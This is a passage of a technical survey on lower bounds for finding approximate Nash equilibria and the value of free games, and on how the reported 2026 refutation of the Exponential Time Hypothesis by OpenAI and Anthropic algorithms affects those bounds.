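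The theorem also means that the market results now need only the usual assumption that some problem in PPAD has no polynomial-time algorithm. Under that assumption, Fisher markets have no PTAS for approximately optimal bundles. Weak approximate equilibria of networks with two strategies and three neighbours per node are also PPAD-hard to find for some constants ε and δ.

### Raising the error by adding players

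All of these lower bounds for bimatrix games hold for some small, unspecified ε. In October 2026, Deng, Li, Wang and Zhang showed in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that finding an ε-Nash equilibrium is hard for every ε below 1 if the game may have more players. Their reduction starts from a game G in which it is hard to find an ε₀-Nash equilibrium for some tiny ε₀. It constructs a game H with C players, where C depends on ε and ε₀ but not on n. Any ε-Nash equilibrium of H yields an ε₀-Nash equilibrium of G in polynomial time.

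Suppose G is a bimatrix game. All C players in H have the same strategies, each of which is a list of t cells of G's payoff table, one for each round of filtering. The filter ranks cells by a score that depends on a probability distribution over cells. The marginals of this distribution give Alice a mixed strategy over rows and Bob a mixed strategy over columns, which are treated as independent. The score of a cell (i, j) is the average of Alice's payoff from row i against Bob's mixed strategy and Bob's payoff from column j against Alice's.

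In the dinner game, suppose the distribution puts probability ½ on "both Italian" and ½ on "both Thai", so that each friend's mix is a fair coin toss. Each friend then earns ½ on average by choosing their favourite restaurant and ¼ by choosing the other. The cell where both pick their favourites has a score of ½, and the two cells in the distribution have scores of ⅜. The gap of ⅛ is what each friend could gain by always choosing their favourite instead of tossing the coin. In general, the highest score minus the average score under the distribution equals the average of the two players' regrets. The two mixes therefore form an approximate equilibrium when most of the probability is on cells with nearly the highest score.

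The game H uses these scores as follows:

1. Each player chooses a list and receives a mass of 1/C, so the total is 1.
2. In each round, the remaining masses define a distribution over the cells that the lists name for that round. The filter reduces the total mass to a fixed fraction q of what it was, by cutting lists whose cells have low scores. Lists whose cells have sufficiently high scores keep all their mass.
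3. After t rounds, a player earns 1 if their list has never lost any mass, and 0 otherwise.

A player who earns 1 still has mass 1/C, and the total mass is now $q^t$. So at most a fraction $q^t$ of the players can earn 1, and the average payoff is at most $q^t$ whatever strategies they use.

To recover an equilibrium of G, the algorithm averages the strategies that the players use in H and runs the same filter on the result. If cells with nearly the highest score hold most of the probability in some round, the algorithm has found an ε₀-Nash equilibrium and stops. Otherwise, the low-scoring cells hold more probability in every round than the filter may remove, so the filter never cuts the highest-scoring cell. A list that names the highest-scoring cell in every round would therefore keep all its mass. In H itself, the masses come from the lists that the players happen to draw instead of from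 the averaged strategies, but with many players the difference is small, and any player who switches to this list earns at least $1-K/\sqrt C$ on average, where K depends on the number of rounds and the fixed parameters but not on n.

If recovery fails, the average gain from switching is therefore at least

$$1-q^t-\frac{K}{\sqrt C} .$$

For ε = 0.9, we choose t so that $q^t$ is below 0.05, then C so that $K/\sqrt C$ is below 0.05. If recovery fails, the average gain is then above 0.9, so the players are not at a 0.9-Nash equilibrium. Recovery therefore succeeds from any 0.9-Nash equilibrium.

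The number of players can stay constant because the proof doesn't need a union bound over all strategies. It only has to control the errors for the lists the players draw and the one list a player switches to. The payoff table has $n^{2tC}$ cells, which is polynomial in n. If C had to grow like log n, the table would have quasi-polynomial size, and the reduction would prove nothing useful. Generative AI tools helped to find and simplify the proof.

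Together with Rubinstein's theorem, the reduction shows that, assuming ETH for PPAD for deterministic algorithms, for every ε below 1 there is a number of players C for which finding an ε-Nash equilibrium takes quasi-polynomial time. More precisely, if the payoff table has size N, no deterministic algorithm finds one in time $N^{O((\log N)^{1-\xi})}$ for any fixed ξ > 0. The same is true if a fixed fraction of the players may be dissatisfied, for any fraction below 1.

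This explains why the error guaranteed for p-player games still approaches 1 as p grows, even though better bimatrix algorithms improve on the guarantee of 1 − 1/p. Polynomial-time algorithms cannot achieve the same constant error below 1 for every fixed number of players, assuming ETH for PPAD. Under the same assumption, the result also rules out a polynomial-time algorithm with error ½ for all graphical games, which an earlier paper had conjectured.

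### The gap for two players

Amplification can't raise the error this way in two-player games, because polynomial-time algorithms already achieve an error of about 0.31. The number of players must grow as ε approaches 1. At ε = 0.9, the hard games must have more than ten players, assuming they are in fact hard, because the 1 − 1/p guarantee already covers games with up to ten.

For bimatrix games, Rubinstein proves that a suitable constant ε exists but gives no value for it. The block construction gives some idea of how small such constants are. Suppose the PCP theorem held with 1% of the nodes allowed to gain more than 0.1 each, and take λ to be exactly 0.01², or 0.0001. If 1% of Alice's nodes could each gain 0.1, the average gain over all her nodes would be 0.001. The reduction multiplies payoffs on the network by λ/18, then divides all payoffs by 3 to keep the total between 0 and 1. Alice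 could then gain only about 2 × 10⁻⁹ by correcting all those nodes, so the theorem would apply only to ε below that. The true permitted fraction of bad nodes may be much smaller than 1%, which would make ε smaller still.

| Result | Players | Errors covered | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubinstein, under ETH for PPAD | 2 | An unspecified small constant | $n^{(\log n)^{1-o(1)}}$ |
| Babichenko and colleagues with OpenAI's PCP theorem, under ETH for PPAD | 2 | An unspecified small constant | $n^{\tilde\Omega(\log n)}$ |
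| Deng, Li, Wang and Zhang, under ETH for PPAD | A constant that depends on ε | Every ε < 1 | $N^{(\log N)^{1-o(1)}}$ |
| Li and Li's algorithm, no assumption | 2 | Every ε above about 0.3095 | Polynomial time is enough |

For some games with many players, the exact threshold for hardness is known. In graphical games with two strategies per player, choosing uniformly at random is always a ½-Nash equilibrium, and finding an ε-Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard for every fixed ε below ½. Finding an ε-well-supported equilibrium of these games is PPAD-hard for every fixed ε below 1. For bimatrix games, the complexity is still open for ε between the unknown constant and 0.3095. An explicit value for the fraction of gates that may fail in the PCP theorem would make that constant explicit, but by the estimate above it would still be many orders of magnitude below 0.3095.

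## Whether the exponent must grow as 1/ε²

The lower bounds for finding an arbitrary ε-Nash equilibrium of a two-player game all keep ε fixed. They show that the exponent must contain about log n, but they are all consistent with a running time of $n^{O(\log n/\varepsilon)}$. At ε = 0.01, and with equal hidden constants, that exponent would be a hundred times smaller than the one in the 2003 search. Settling the dependence on ε requires a lower bound in which ε shrinks as n grows.

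Golowich proved such a bound in September 2026, along with a parallel one for free games. According to the paper, OpenAI's AI model GPT-5.6-sol ultra helped generate the results.

### The theorem and its range

Let ε depend on n, and suppose that it tends to zero but stays well above $1/\sqrt n$, so that $\varepsilon\sqrt n$ tends to infinity. Under the PCP and ETH statements for PPAD, no algorithm finds an ε-Nash equilibrium of every bimatrix game in time

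$$n^{\left((\log n)/\varepsilon^2\right)^{1-c}}$$

for any fixed c > 0. The theorem also requires ε to be "slowly decreasing". This rules out only sudden jumps: ε must never rise, and it may fall by at most a constant factor when n goes up by one. Both ε = 1/log n and $\varepsilon=n^{-0.4}$ qualify. OpenAI's PCP theorem has since established the first assumption, which leaves only ETH for PPAD.

At ε = 1/log n, the 2003 search takes time $n^{O(\log^3 n)}$. The theorem rules out an algorithm with log n/ε in the exponent, which would take $n^{O(\log^2 n)}$. The same argument rules out any single algorithm that runs in time $n^{O(\log n/\varepsilon^{1.99})}$ for all n and ε.

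The constant c weakens the theorem when ε shrinks very slowly. At ε = 1/log log n, the factor 1/ε² is only (log log n)², which is smaller than the factor of about $(\log n)^c$ that the theorem loses. The theorem therefore can't distinguish 1/ε² from 1/ε there, but it can once 1/ε is at least some fixed power of log n. For a fixed ε, it adds nothing to Rubinstein's bound, and an algorithm that beats 1/ε² only when n is extremely large compared with 1/ε remains possible.

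At the other end of the range, the limit $1/\sqrt n$ is natural because at $\varepsilon=1/\sqrt n$ the 2003 search is already slower than the exact search through all $2^{2n}$ pairs of supports. Just above it, at $\varepsilon=n^{-0.49}$, the theorem implies that any algorithm needs roughly $2^{n^{0.98}}$ time, up to an arbitrarily small loss in the power of $n$. Exhaustive search over supports is therefore close to optimal even for this approximate problem. The older PPAD-completeness theorem covers the same errors, but a reduction that enlarges an instance from size $m$ to size $m^d$ gives a lower bound of only about $2^{n^{1/d}}$.

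### What equal blocks lose

In the block construction of Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein, Alice and Bob each play one block of a network and earn payoffs only on the edges between their blocks. The network has m nodes on each side, each with at most three neighbours, and each block has k nodes. Under the assumptions above, solving the network takes time $2^{\tilde\Omega(m)}$.

The network has at most 3m edges and (m/k)² pairs of blocks, so an average pair shares at most 3k²/m edges. This is a constant when k is about √m. With smaller blocks, most pairs share no edge and contribute nothing to the payoffs. If a fixed fraction of Alice's nodes could each gain a fixed amount by changing strategy, correcting all of them would then raise her average payoff in the game by only about k²/m. If ε were larger than that, the strategies in an ε-Nash equilibrium would not need to depend on the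 network at all.

The construction therefore needs k²/m to be at least of order ε, so k is about $\sqrt{\varepsilon m}$. Naming a block's strategies takes k bits, and if we ignore logarithmic factors, log n is about k. This gives

$$m\approx\frac{\log^2 n}{\varepsilon},\qquad 2^m\approx n^{\log n/\varepsilon}.$$

The lower bound for free games by Aaronson and colleagues has 1/ε in its exponent for the same reason. In their reduction, the Merlins receive lists of about $\sqrt{\varepsilon m}$ items, and an unsatisfiable formula then lowers the value of the game by only about ε.

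### Blocks of unequal size

Golowich keeps every pair of blocks useful by making Alice's blocks large and Bob's small. Alice's side has t blocks of h nodes and Bob's side has h blocks of t nodes, where t is much smaller than h and th is about m. There are again about m pairs of blocks for at most 3m edges, so the average pair shares a constant number of edges, however small t is.

No pair of blocks may share too many edges, because that would widen the range of the payoffs. Golowich splits Alice's side into arbitrary blocks, then colours Bob's nodes so that any two with neighbours in the same one of Alice's blocks get different colours. Each colour class then contains at most one node with a neighbour in a given block of Alice's. If each of Bob's blocks consists of a constant number of colour classes, no pair of blocks shares more than a constant number of edges.

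Listing Bob's strategies causes no difficulty, because a block of t nodes has only $2^t$ combinations. Alice's blocks have $2^h$ combinations, and h is at least about √m, so listing them all would make the game even larger than the one with equal blocks.

### A short list of sign vectors

To shorten Alice's list, we write each node's two strategies as −1 and +1. A node that randomises has an average value between −1 and 1, so the averages for a block of h nodes form a point in the cube $[-1,1]^h$. If Alice can use all $2^h$ sign vectors, her mixtures fill the cube. With a shorter list, they fill only the convex hull of its vectors, but this hull can still contain a smaller copy of the cube.

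The simplest example is a Hadamard matrix, a square table of signs in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. For h = 4 the rows are

$$(+,+,+,+),\quad(+,-,+,-),\quad(+,+,-,-),\quad(+,-,-,+).$$

The four rows and their negatives make 8 vectors, half of the 16 corners of the cube. Their convex hull contains every point whose coordinates lie between −½ and ½. For example, the average of the first three rows and the negative of the fourth is (½, ½, ½, −½). In general, 2h vectors are enough for a cube of half-width $1/\sqrt h$. With 1,024 nodes in a block, Alice needs 2,048 vectors instead of $2^{1024}$, and her values shrink by a factor of 32.

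A longer list gives a larger cube. Golowich divides the h positions into t groups. Each vector starts from one of h⁴ fixed patterns of signs that look random, and then flips all the signs in any chosen groups, which gives $h^4 2^t$ vectors in total. Their hull contains the cube with half-width

$$\rho=\frac14\sqrt{\frac th}.$$

The square root comes from the usual size of a random sum. The hull contains this cube if, for any weights on the positions, some vector on the list has a weighted sum of at least ρ times the total size of the weights. Let every weight be +1 or −1, so their total size is h. In a group of h/t positions, a random-looking pattern gives a sum of about $\sqrt{h/t}$ in absolute value. Flipping the groups with negative sums makes all t sums positive, and their total is about $\sqrt{th}$, which is $\sqrt{t/h}$ times h. The signs only need to behave independently in any four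 positions, so h⁴ patterns are enough.

### Payoffs at a smaller scale

Alice now represents a node's value $x_i$ by an average sign of $\rho x_i$. Because each node has only two strategies, its gain on an edge is linear in its own value and in its neighbour's. Multiplying all of Alice's values by ρ therefore multiplies every gain on the edges by ρ, including Bob's, which depend on Alice's values. Golowich also multiplies by ρ the part of Bob's payoff that doesn't depend on a node's neighbours, so that it doesn't outweigh the rest.

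Since h is about m/t, the scale ρ is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac th}\approx\frac{t}{\sqrt m}.$$

Equal blocks of size t would have given t²/m, the square of this. The shorter list of vectors reduces the gains, but much less than having most pairs of blocks share no edges.

### Keeping Alice inside the small cube

The hull of Alice's list extends well beyond the small cube. If she always plays the same vector, every coordinate of her average is −1 or 1. Dividing by ρ to recover the nodes' values then gives numbers of size 1/ρ, but a node's value can't exceed 1, so such an equilibrium would give no information about the network.

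Golowich prevents this by giving Bob extra strategies. In each one, Bob names either a position and a sign or nothing for each of Alice's blocks. When Alice plays a block with a vector v, Bob receives the entry of v at the position he named for that block, multiplied by his chosen sign, minus ρ. Alice loses the same amount. If her average in every position lies between −ρ and ρ, none of these strategies earns Bob anything on average. If some average is ρ + 0.1, naming that position with a plus sign earns him 0.1 on average when she plays that block. The payoffs from the network are smaller than these punishments by a factor of about $10^7$, so Alice loses more by leaving the small cube than she can gain. Bob has $(2h+1)^t$ such strategies, and specifying one takes about t log h bits, which still fits the size of the game.

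The players must also choose their blocks almost uniformly, as in the older construction. Bob can check this with one extra strategy for each way of assigning signs to Alice's t blocks. Alice would need $2^h$ strategies to check Bob's h blocks in the same way, so she reuses the short list of sign vectors. This list detects uneven play only at strength ρ, but that is enough because Bob's profit from playing unevenly is also of order ρ.

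Finally, both players need a reason to use the extra strategies as well as the main ones. A game with much higher stakes provides one. Alice wins this game if both players choose the same kind of strategy, and Bob wins if they choose different kinds. In any ε-Nash equilibrium, each player then uses each kind with probability between ¼ and ¾.

### The arithmetic

An ε-Nash equilibrium of this game gives a good solution for the network if ε is at most a small constant times $t/\sqrt m$. So t is about $\varepsilon\sqrt m$, and log n is about t if we again ignore logarithmic factors. Therefore

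$$m\approx\left(\frac{\log n}{\varepsilon}\right)^2,\qquad 2^m\approx 2^{\log^2 n/\varepsilon^2}=n^{\log n/\varepsilon^2}.$$

Take a network with m = 10⁸ nodes on each side and ε = 0.01, with all constants set to 1.

| | Equal blocks | Unequal blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's side | 100,000 blocks of 1,000 nodes | 100 blocks of 1,000,000 nodes |
| Bob's side | 100,000 blocks of 1,000 nodes | 1,000,000 blocks of 100 nodes |
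| Scale of the gains | k²/m = 0.01 | t/√m = 0.01 |
| log n | 1,000 | 100 |
| $2^m$ as a power of n | $n^{100{,}000}=n^{\log n/\varepsilon}$ | $n^{1{,}000{,}000}=n^{\log n/\varepsilon^2}$ |

Both games encode the same network at the same accuracy, but the second has $2^{100}$ strategies per player instead of $2^{1000}$. With equal blocks, a game of the smaller size could encode a network with only 10⁶ nodes on each side.

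The logarithmic factors are large in this example. Naming one of Bob's punishing strategies takes 21 bits for each of Alice's 100 blocks, so log n is about 2,100. Then log² n/ε² is 4.4 × 10¹⁰, about 440 times as large as m. This ratio grows only like log² m, so any fixed positive power of (log n)/ε² eventually exceeds it. The theorem can therefore allow any c > 0 but not c = 0.

When ε falls to about $1/\sqrt m$, t reaches its minimum of 1. Alice then has a single block containing all her nodes, and each of Bob's blocks is a single node. If Alice's vectors are the rows of a Hadamard matrix, the game has only O(m) strategies per player, so n is of order 1/ε². This explains the limit $\varepsilon=1/\sqrt n$ in the theorem.

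### Free games

For free games, n is replaced by N, the number of entries in the table that describes the game. Aaronson and colleagues had an algorithm with log N/ε² in the exponent and a lower bound with log N/ε, and listed among their open problems: "What is the right dependence on ε?" Golowich's second theorem answers it. Under ETH, no deterministic algorithm estimates the value to within ε in time

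$$N^{\left((\log N)/\varepsilon^2\right)^{1-c}}$$

for any fixed c > 0, if ε tends to zero but stays above $2^{-\alpha\sqrt{\log N}}$ for a certain small constant α. As before, ε must not jump.

The older lower bound uses games whose value is either 1 or at most 1 − ε. The sampling algorithm can tell these apart with only log N/ε in the exponent, so for these games the two bounds already match up to logarithmic factors. The 2014 paper by Aaronson and colleagues conjectured that games with values near ½ would give a lower bound with 1/ε² in the exponent. Telling a coin that lands heads with probability ½ + ε from a fair one takes about 1/ε² tosses. The values of Golowich's games are indeed ½ plus an amount of order ε.

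The construction again uses blocks of unequal size and a short list of sign vectors, but the two Merlins share one score, so Arthur can't pay one of them to punish the other. He uses random signs instead:

1. The source is a constraint problem with m variables on each side. Either some assignment satisfies every constraint or no assignment satisfies more than a fraction $2^{-24}$ of them.
2. Arthur sends the second Merlin a block of t right-hand variables. This Merlin gives a value for each variable, and for every constraint on them also claims a value for the left-hand variable.
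3. Arthur sends the first Merlin a block of h left-hand variables, a random rule that turns each possible value into a sign, and a random sign for each position. This Merlin replies with one vector from the short list.
4. For every constraint between the blocks that the second Merlin's values satisfy, Arthur multiplies the vector's entry, the random sign for that position and the sign of the claimed value. He accepts with probability ½ plus a small constant times the sum of these products.

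If the constraints are satisfiable, the first Merlin can work out which pattern of signs Arthur hopes to see. The list always contains a vector that matches any given pattern better than chance by an amount of order ρ. If the constraints are far from satisfiable, the second Merlin must claim conflicting values for the same variable in different blocks, and their signs mostly cancel out. The random signs at each position also stop the first Merlin from exploiting vectors outside the small cube, because a short list can't contain a close match for most random patterns. The values in the two cases differ by at least 4ε, so an estimate to within ε tells them apart.

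This theorem covers a narrower range of ε than the theorem for equilibria because of the random signs. Their description is part of the first Merlin's question and takes more than log² h bits, where h is roughly (log N)/ε². The whole question must fit into log N bits, so log(1/ε) can be at most of order $\sqrt{\log N}$. This range includes ε = 1/log N but not $\varepsilon=N^{-0.1}$.

The same lower bound applies to dense constraint problems whose variables can take polynomially many values, and to the polynomial optimisation problems that Bernasconi and colleagues studied, because both include free games as special cases. A general algorithm for either class therefore can't replace 1/ε² with 1/ε.

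The theorem for free games assumes ETH, which OpenAI refuted a month after Golowich's paper appeared. The theorem's proof uses ETH only to rule out algorithms that solve 3SAT in time $2^{m^{1-\delta}}$ for a fixed δ > 0, so the Satisfiability Hypothesis can replace ETH. The theorem for Nash equilibria doesn't depend on ETH for 3SAT.

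## What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

OpenAI posted its refutation of ETH on 17 October 2026 and announced it on 26 October. For every fixed k, its algorithm solves k-SAT, in which each clause contains at most k variables, on formulas with m variables in time

$$2^{O\left(m\log\log m/\sqrt{\log m}\right)}$$

times a polynomial in the length of the formula. It also counts the satisfying assignments and needs only polynomial memory. If there are at most a constant number of clauses per variable, the factor log log m disappears. The exponent grows more slowly than cm for every c > 0, which ETH had declared impossible. Anthropic's algorithm has the same running time.

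OpenAI also proved the result in Lean, software that checks every step of a proof, though according to Computational Complexity the Lean version has a slightly weaker bound. Szeider checked the statement that Lean verified and found that it expresses the intended theorem. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted proofs that aim for simplicity rather than the best bound. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass added an 18-page elementary proof in November.

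OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead the work of understanding, checking and publishing the refutation, and Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, who proposed ETH. Impagliazzo found the first version of the proof completely unreadable, according to *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026, *China Science Daily*). The group plans a fully human-readable proof, an online review meeting before the end of 2026 and an in-person meeting in 2027.

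### How the algorithms count

Exhaustive search takes $2^m$ steps because the clauses link the variables. If the variables split into two halves with no clause in common, we could count the satisfying assignments of each half separately and multiply the two counts, in about $2^{m/2}$ steps. OpenAI's algorithm changes the formula so that it splits this way, then recovers the original count.

Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, illustrate this with the formula "(x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃)", which has five satisfying assignments. Each clause scores 1 if it holds and 0 if it fails, and the product of the two scores, summed over all eight assignments, is 5. Replacing x₂ in the second clause with the blend (1 − T)x₂ + Tx₃ changes the total to 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second clause contains only x₃, so the clauses share no variables and the total is 3 ×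 1 = 3. This value and the slope there, −2, determine the line, which gives 5 at T = 0.

For a large formula the total is a polynomial of high degree, so the algorithm needs its value and several derivatives at a number of points where the formula splits. Some links between the parts remain even at these points, and the algorithm handles them by trying all values of a few summaries, such as the number of true variables in a group.

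This method gives almost the bound above. To get the bound itself, both companies use networks of tables. In Anthropic's version, a network has K nodes. Each pair of nodes shares a string of bits, and each node has a table indexed by its strings. The count is the sum, over all settings of the strings, of the product of the table entries. The algorithm rewrites the condition that nodes agree on their shared strings as a sum of positive and negative terms, each of which is quick to evaluate. It then merges groups of nodes and repeats the process on the smaller network.

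Each additional level of this recursion squares the number of nodes it can handle and reduces the overhead per shared bit by a factor of about √2. Reaching K nodes takes about log log K levels, so the exponent falls by a factor of about √(log K). Since log K is proportional to log m, this gives the square root in the running time.

### No gain on any real formula

The hidden constants make the algorithms useless in practice. Dias and Lima calculate that if the constant in OpenAI's exponent were 3, with natural logarithms, the bound would beat exhaustive search only for more than about $10^{126}$ variables. Szeider calculates from OpenAI's parameters that the algorithm behind the main theorem is an exhaustive search whenever the formula has fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits.

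*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) compares Anthropic's algorithm with the best earlier methods in the same way. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, tightening the proof lowered the size at which Anthropic's algorithm becomes faster from about $2^{33858}$ clauses to about $2^{420}$. For general 3SAT, the estimated crossover is still $2^{8.6\times10^9}$ variables. Better constants wouldn't help enough, because the √(log m) saving grows so slowly.

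### The older hypothesis

The new exponent, m log log m/√(log m), is smaller than m by a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of m. It therefore doesn't contradict the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990, nine years before ETH. They stated it for formulas with clauses of any length and measured running time by formula length. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, by the MIT Hardness Group (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026), proves that this is equivalent to the statement about 3SAT with m variables.

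The proof has to deal with the fact that a formula on m variables can have on the order of m³ clauses, so it can be much longer than m. Sparsification writes any 3SAT formula as an "or" of $2^{O(m^{1-\gamma})}$ formulas, each with $O(m^{1+C\gamma})$ clauses, where C is a constant and we can choose γ. Suppose C = 10 and some algorithm solves formulas of size s in time $2^{s^{0.9}}$. With γ = 0.01 there are $2^{O(m^{0.99})}$ formulas of size about $m^{1.1}$, and each takes time $2^{O(m^{0.99})}$ because 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. The total is still $2^{O(m^{0.99})}$. In the same way, any algorithm whose exponent is a fixed power of s below 1 gives one whose exponent is a fixed power of m below 1.

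Majdoddin proves a limit that bears on whether a better version of the new algorithms could refute this hypothesis too. It applies to *grid algorithms*, a class that includes Anthropic's recursion. Each of them needs time of about $2^{S/\log K}$, where S is the total number of shared bits. Since every pair of nodes shares at least one bit, log K is at most about ½ log S, so a grid algorithm can reduce the exponent by only a logarithmic factor. The limit doesn't cover OpenAI's algorithm or steps that combine tables in more complicated ways, so it is evidence only about this one method, not about how hard satisfiability is.

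### Finding a near-best equilibrium

The lower bounds of Braverman and colleagues and of Deligkas and colleagues assumed ETH. Brunner and colleagues prove a general theorem that shows what remains of such bounds. Let s be the number of variables plus clauses in a 3SAT formula. Suppose a reduction takes time $2^{O(s^\alpha)}$ for some α < 1 and produces an instance in which some parameter N is at most $s^{b+o(1)}$. Under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, no algorithm then solves the target problem in time

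$$2^{O(N^{1/b-\delta})}$$

times a polynomial in the length of the instance, for any fixed δ > 0.

Their examples don't include equilibria, but birthday repetition fits the theorem with N = log n. Both reductions turn a formula of size s into a game with log n = $s^{1/2+o(1)}$, so b = ½. Writing down the game takes time polynomial in n, which is less than $2^{O(s^{0.6})}$. The theorem therefore rules out time

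$$2^{O((\log n)^{2-\delta})}=n^{O((\log n)^{1-\delta})}.$$

With δ = 0.1, for example, an algorithm that fast would decide satisfiability in time about $2^{s^{0.95}}$.

The argument also works under a weaker assumption than the Satisfiability Hypothesis. If satisfiability needed only about $2^{s^\beta}$ time, the same arithmetic would give a lower bound of about $n^{(\log n)^{2\beta-1}}$. At β = 0.9 this is $n^{(\log n)^{0.8}}$, which still rules out a polynomial-time algorithm. At β = ½ the bound falls to about $n$, which is too weak to rule one out.

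Brunner and colleagues also discuss a family of stronger hypotheses, one for each constant c > 0, stating that no algorithm solves satisfiability on formulas of length L in time $2^{L/(\log L)^c}$. The new algorithms refute those with c < ½ and leave the rest open. Under any of the open ones, the bound of Deligkas and colleagues keeps its original form, $n^{\tilde\Omega(\log n)}$, because their reduction loses only powers of log s, which the tilde already hides.

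### Free games and dense graphs

The lower bound for free games at a fixed error changes in the same way. Golowich's sharper bound, with 1/ε² in the exponent, doesn't change, because it already excludes only running times that save a fixed power in the exponent. Moshkovitz and Raz's PCP theorem turns a formula of size s into Golowich's starting problem with only $s^{1+o(1)}$ variables, which is a small enough increase to leave such a bound intact.

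For the problem of finding the densest set of h vertices in a graph, replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis weakens the hardness result slightly. Under ETH, Manurangsi had ruled out polynomial-time algorithms that come within a factor $N^{1/(\log\log N)^c}$ of the best density on graphs with N vertices, for some constant c. Under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, he rules out the smaller factor $2^{(\log N)^{1-\delta}}$ for every fixed δ > 0.

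### Finding any equilibrium

The lower bounds for finding an arbitrary equilibrium survive because, as *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* notes, ETH for PPAD allows savings of a power of log m in the exponent.

We can see how close the new algorithms come to contradicting it by writing End-of-Line as a formula. A vertex v is the end of a path if exactly one of P(S(v)) = v and S(P(v)) = v holds. Checking both takes two copies of each circuit. With one variable for each bit of v and for each gate, a constant number of short clauses per gate describes the whole computation. If the circuits have g gates, the formula has O(g) variables and clauses, and the new algorithms find an end in time

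$$2^{O(g/\sqrt{\log g})},$$

fixing one variable at a time to recover the solution.

When g is proportional to m, this beats exhaustive search, so a version of the conjecture that required time $2^{\Omega(m)}$ for circuits of size O(m) would now be false. But the conjecture allows circuits with m log m gates or more. For g = m log m, the exponent above is about m√(log m), so this is slower than trying all $2^m$ names.

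The same formula shows that ETH for PPAD implies the Satisfiability Hypothesis. If satisfiability had an algorithm that saved a fixed power in the exponent, End-of-Line would have one too, because the formula is longer than m by only a polylogarithmic factor. More precisely, ETH for PPAD implies that satisfiability takes time $2^{L/(\log L)^c}$ for some c. It therefore also implies the original $n^{\tilde\Omega(\log n)}$ bound of Deligkas and colleagues for near-best equilibria, at every ε below ⅛.

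ETH for PPAD is thus the riskier assumption, and the refutation weakens the case for it. Its main support is a lower bound for algorithms that only evaluate the circuits. Satisfiability has a similar lower bound: an algorithm that can only test assignments needs about $2^m$ tests in the worst case. The October algorithms did better by using the structure of the formula. So far they have reduced the exponent by less than a logarithmic factor, and a reduction of this size for End-of-Line would not weaken the bounds for equilibria.

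### Planted cliques

The lower bound for near-best welfare at every ε below ½ depends on the planted clique conjecture, which concerns random graphs. Nobody has derived this conjecture from ETH, so the refutation doesn't remove any support for it. The new algorithms also give no obvious way to find planted cliques faster. A clique of size proportional to log m in a graph with m vertices can be specified in about log² m bits, but a formula that checks those bits must also encode the graph, which has about m²/2 pairs of vertices.

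Brunner and colleagues mention a recent faster algorithm for finding a clique of k vertices. On graphs whose vertices form k rows of k, with one clique member in each row, it improves only the constant in the exponent. An improvement of that size for planted cliques would leave the bound $m^{\Omega(\log m)}$ in place. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, uses another assumption about cliques that the refutation leaves open. It assumes that no algorithm finds a clique of k vertices in time F(k) times a fixed polynomial, for any computable function F. This assumption concerns the worst case, so it does not imply anything about random graphs.

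The table lists the main lower bounds. In the rows with δ or c, the bound holds for every fixed positive value.

| Problem | Assumption when published | Assumption needed now | Time needed now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-best welfare, every ε < ⅛ | ETH | Satisfiability Hypothesis | $n^{(\log n)^{1-\delta}}$ |
| Near-best welfare, every ε < ½ | Planted clique conjecture | The same | $n^{\Omega(\log n)}$ |
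| Any equilibrium, small constant ε | ETH for PPAD | The same | $n^{\tilde\Omega(\log n)}$ |
| Any equilibrium, shrinking ε | PCP and ETH for PPAD | ETH for PPAD | $n^{((\log n)/\varepsilon^2)^{1-c}}$ |
| Constantly many players, every ε < 1, payoff table of size N | ETH for PPAD | The same | $N^{(\log N)^{1-o(1)}}$ |
| Anonymous game, m players, three strategies, error 1/m | ETH for PPAD | The same | $m^{(\log m)^{1-o(1)}}$ |
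| Value of a free game with N table entries, shrinking ε | ETH | Satisfiability Hypothesis | $N^{((\log N)/\varepsilon^2)^{1-c}}$ |

### Whether equilibrium search gets faster

A faster 3SAT algorithm speeds up another problem if we can write that problem as a short enough formula. This works for Cluster Editing, which asks whether adding or deleting at most k edges can turn a graph into separate cliques. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) shows that the running time's dependence on k can now be $2^{o(k)}$.

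Other problems need formulas that are too long for the saving to help. If a solution must be a connected set of vertices, for example, the natural formula for a graph with m vertices has about m log m variables, as *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) points out. The extra factor of log m is larger than the saving of √(log m). Computational Complexity lists Subset Sum and the Travelling Salesman problem as other cases with no gain.

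For approximate equilibria of a general bimatrix game, the obstacle is much larger. The 2003 search guesses about log² n/ε² bits, which name the strategies on the two lists. A formula with only these bits as variables needs long clauses, because each payoff depends on the names of two strategies, which take 2 log n bits. The exponent in Anthropic's bound contains the square of the clause length, which adds a factor of about log² n, far more than the algorithm saves.

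Short clauses require extra variables for the intermediate steps of the computation. The formula must also include the 2n² entries of the payoff tables, so this direct encoding has at least on the order of n² variables. The resulting bound of about $2^{n^2/\sqrt{\log n}}$ is far worse than $n^{O(\log n)}$, and even worse than trying all pairs of supports. Molter describes the same choice between long clauses and too many variables for the k×k clique problem.

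Equilibria of sparse networks do become slightly easier to find. Take a polymatrix game with M players, two strategies each and at most three neighbours per player, and fix ε. If we round each probability in an exact equilibrium to a multiple of a small constant, every payoff changes only slightly, so the result is an ε-Nash equilibrium. Each player's probability then takes a constant number of bits. Whether a player can gain more than ε depends only on that player's bits and those of three neighbours, so a constant number of short clauses per player is enough. The formula has O(M) variables and clauses, and the new algorithms find an equilibrium in time

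$$2^{O(M/\sqrt{\log M})}$$

instead of the $2^{O(M)}$ that trying all rounded probabilities takes.

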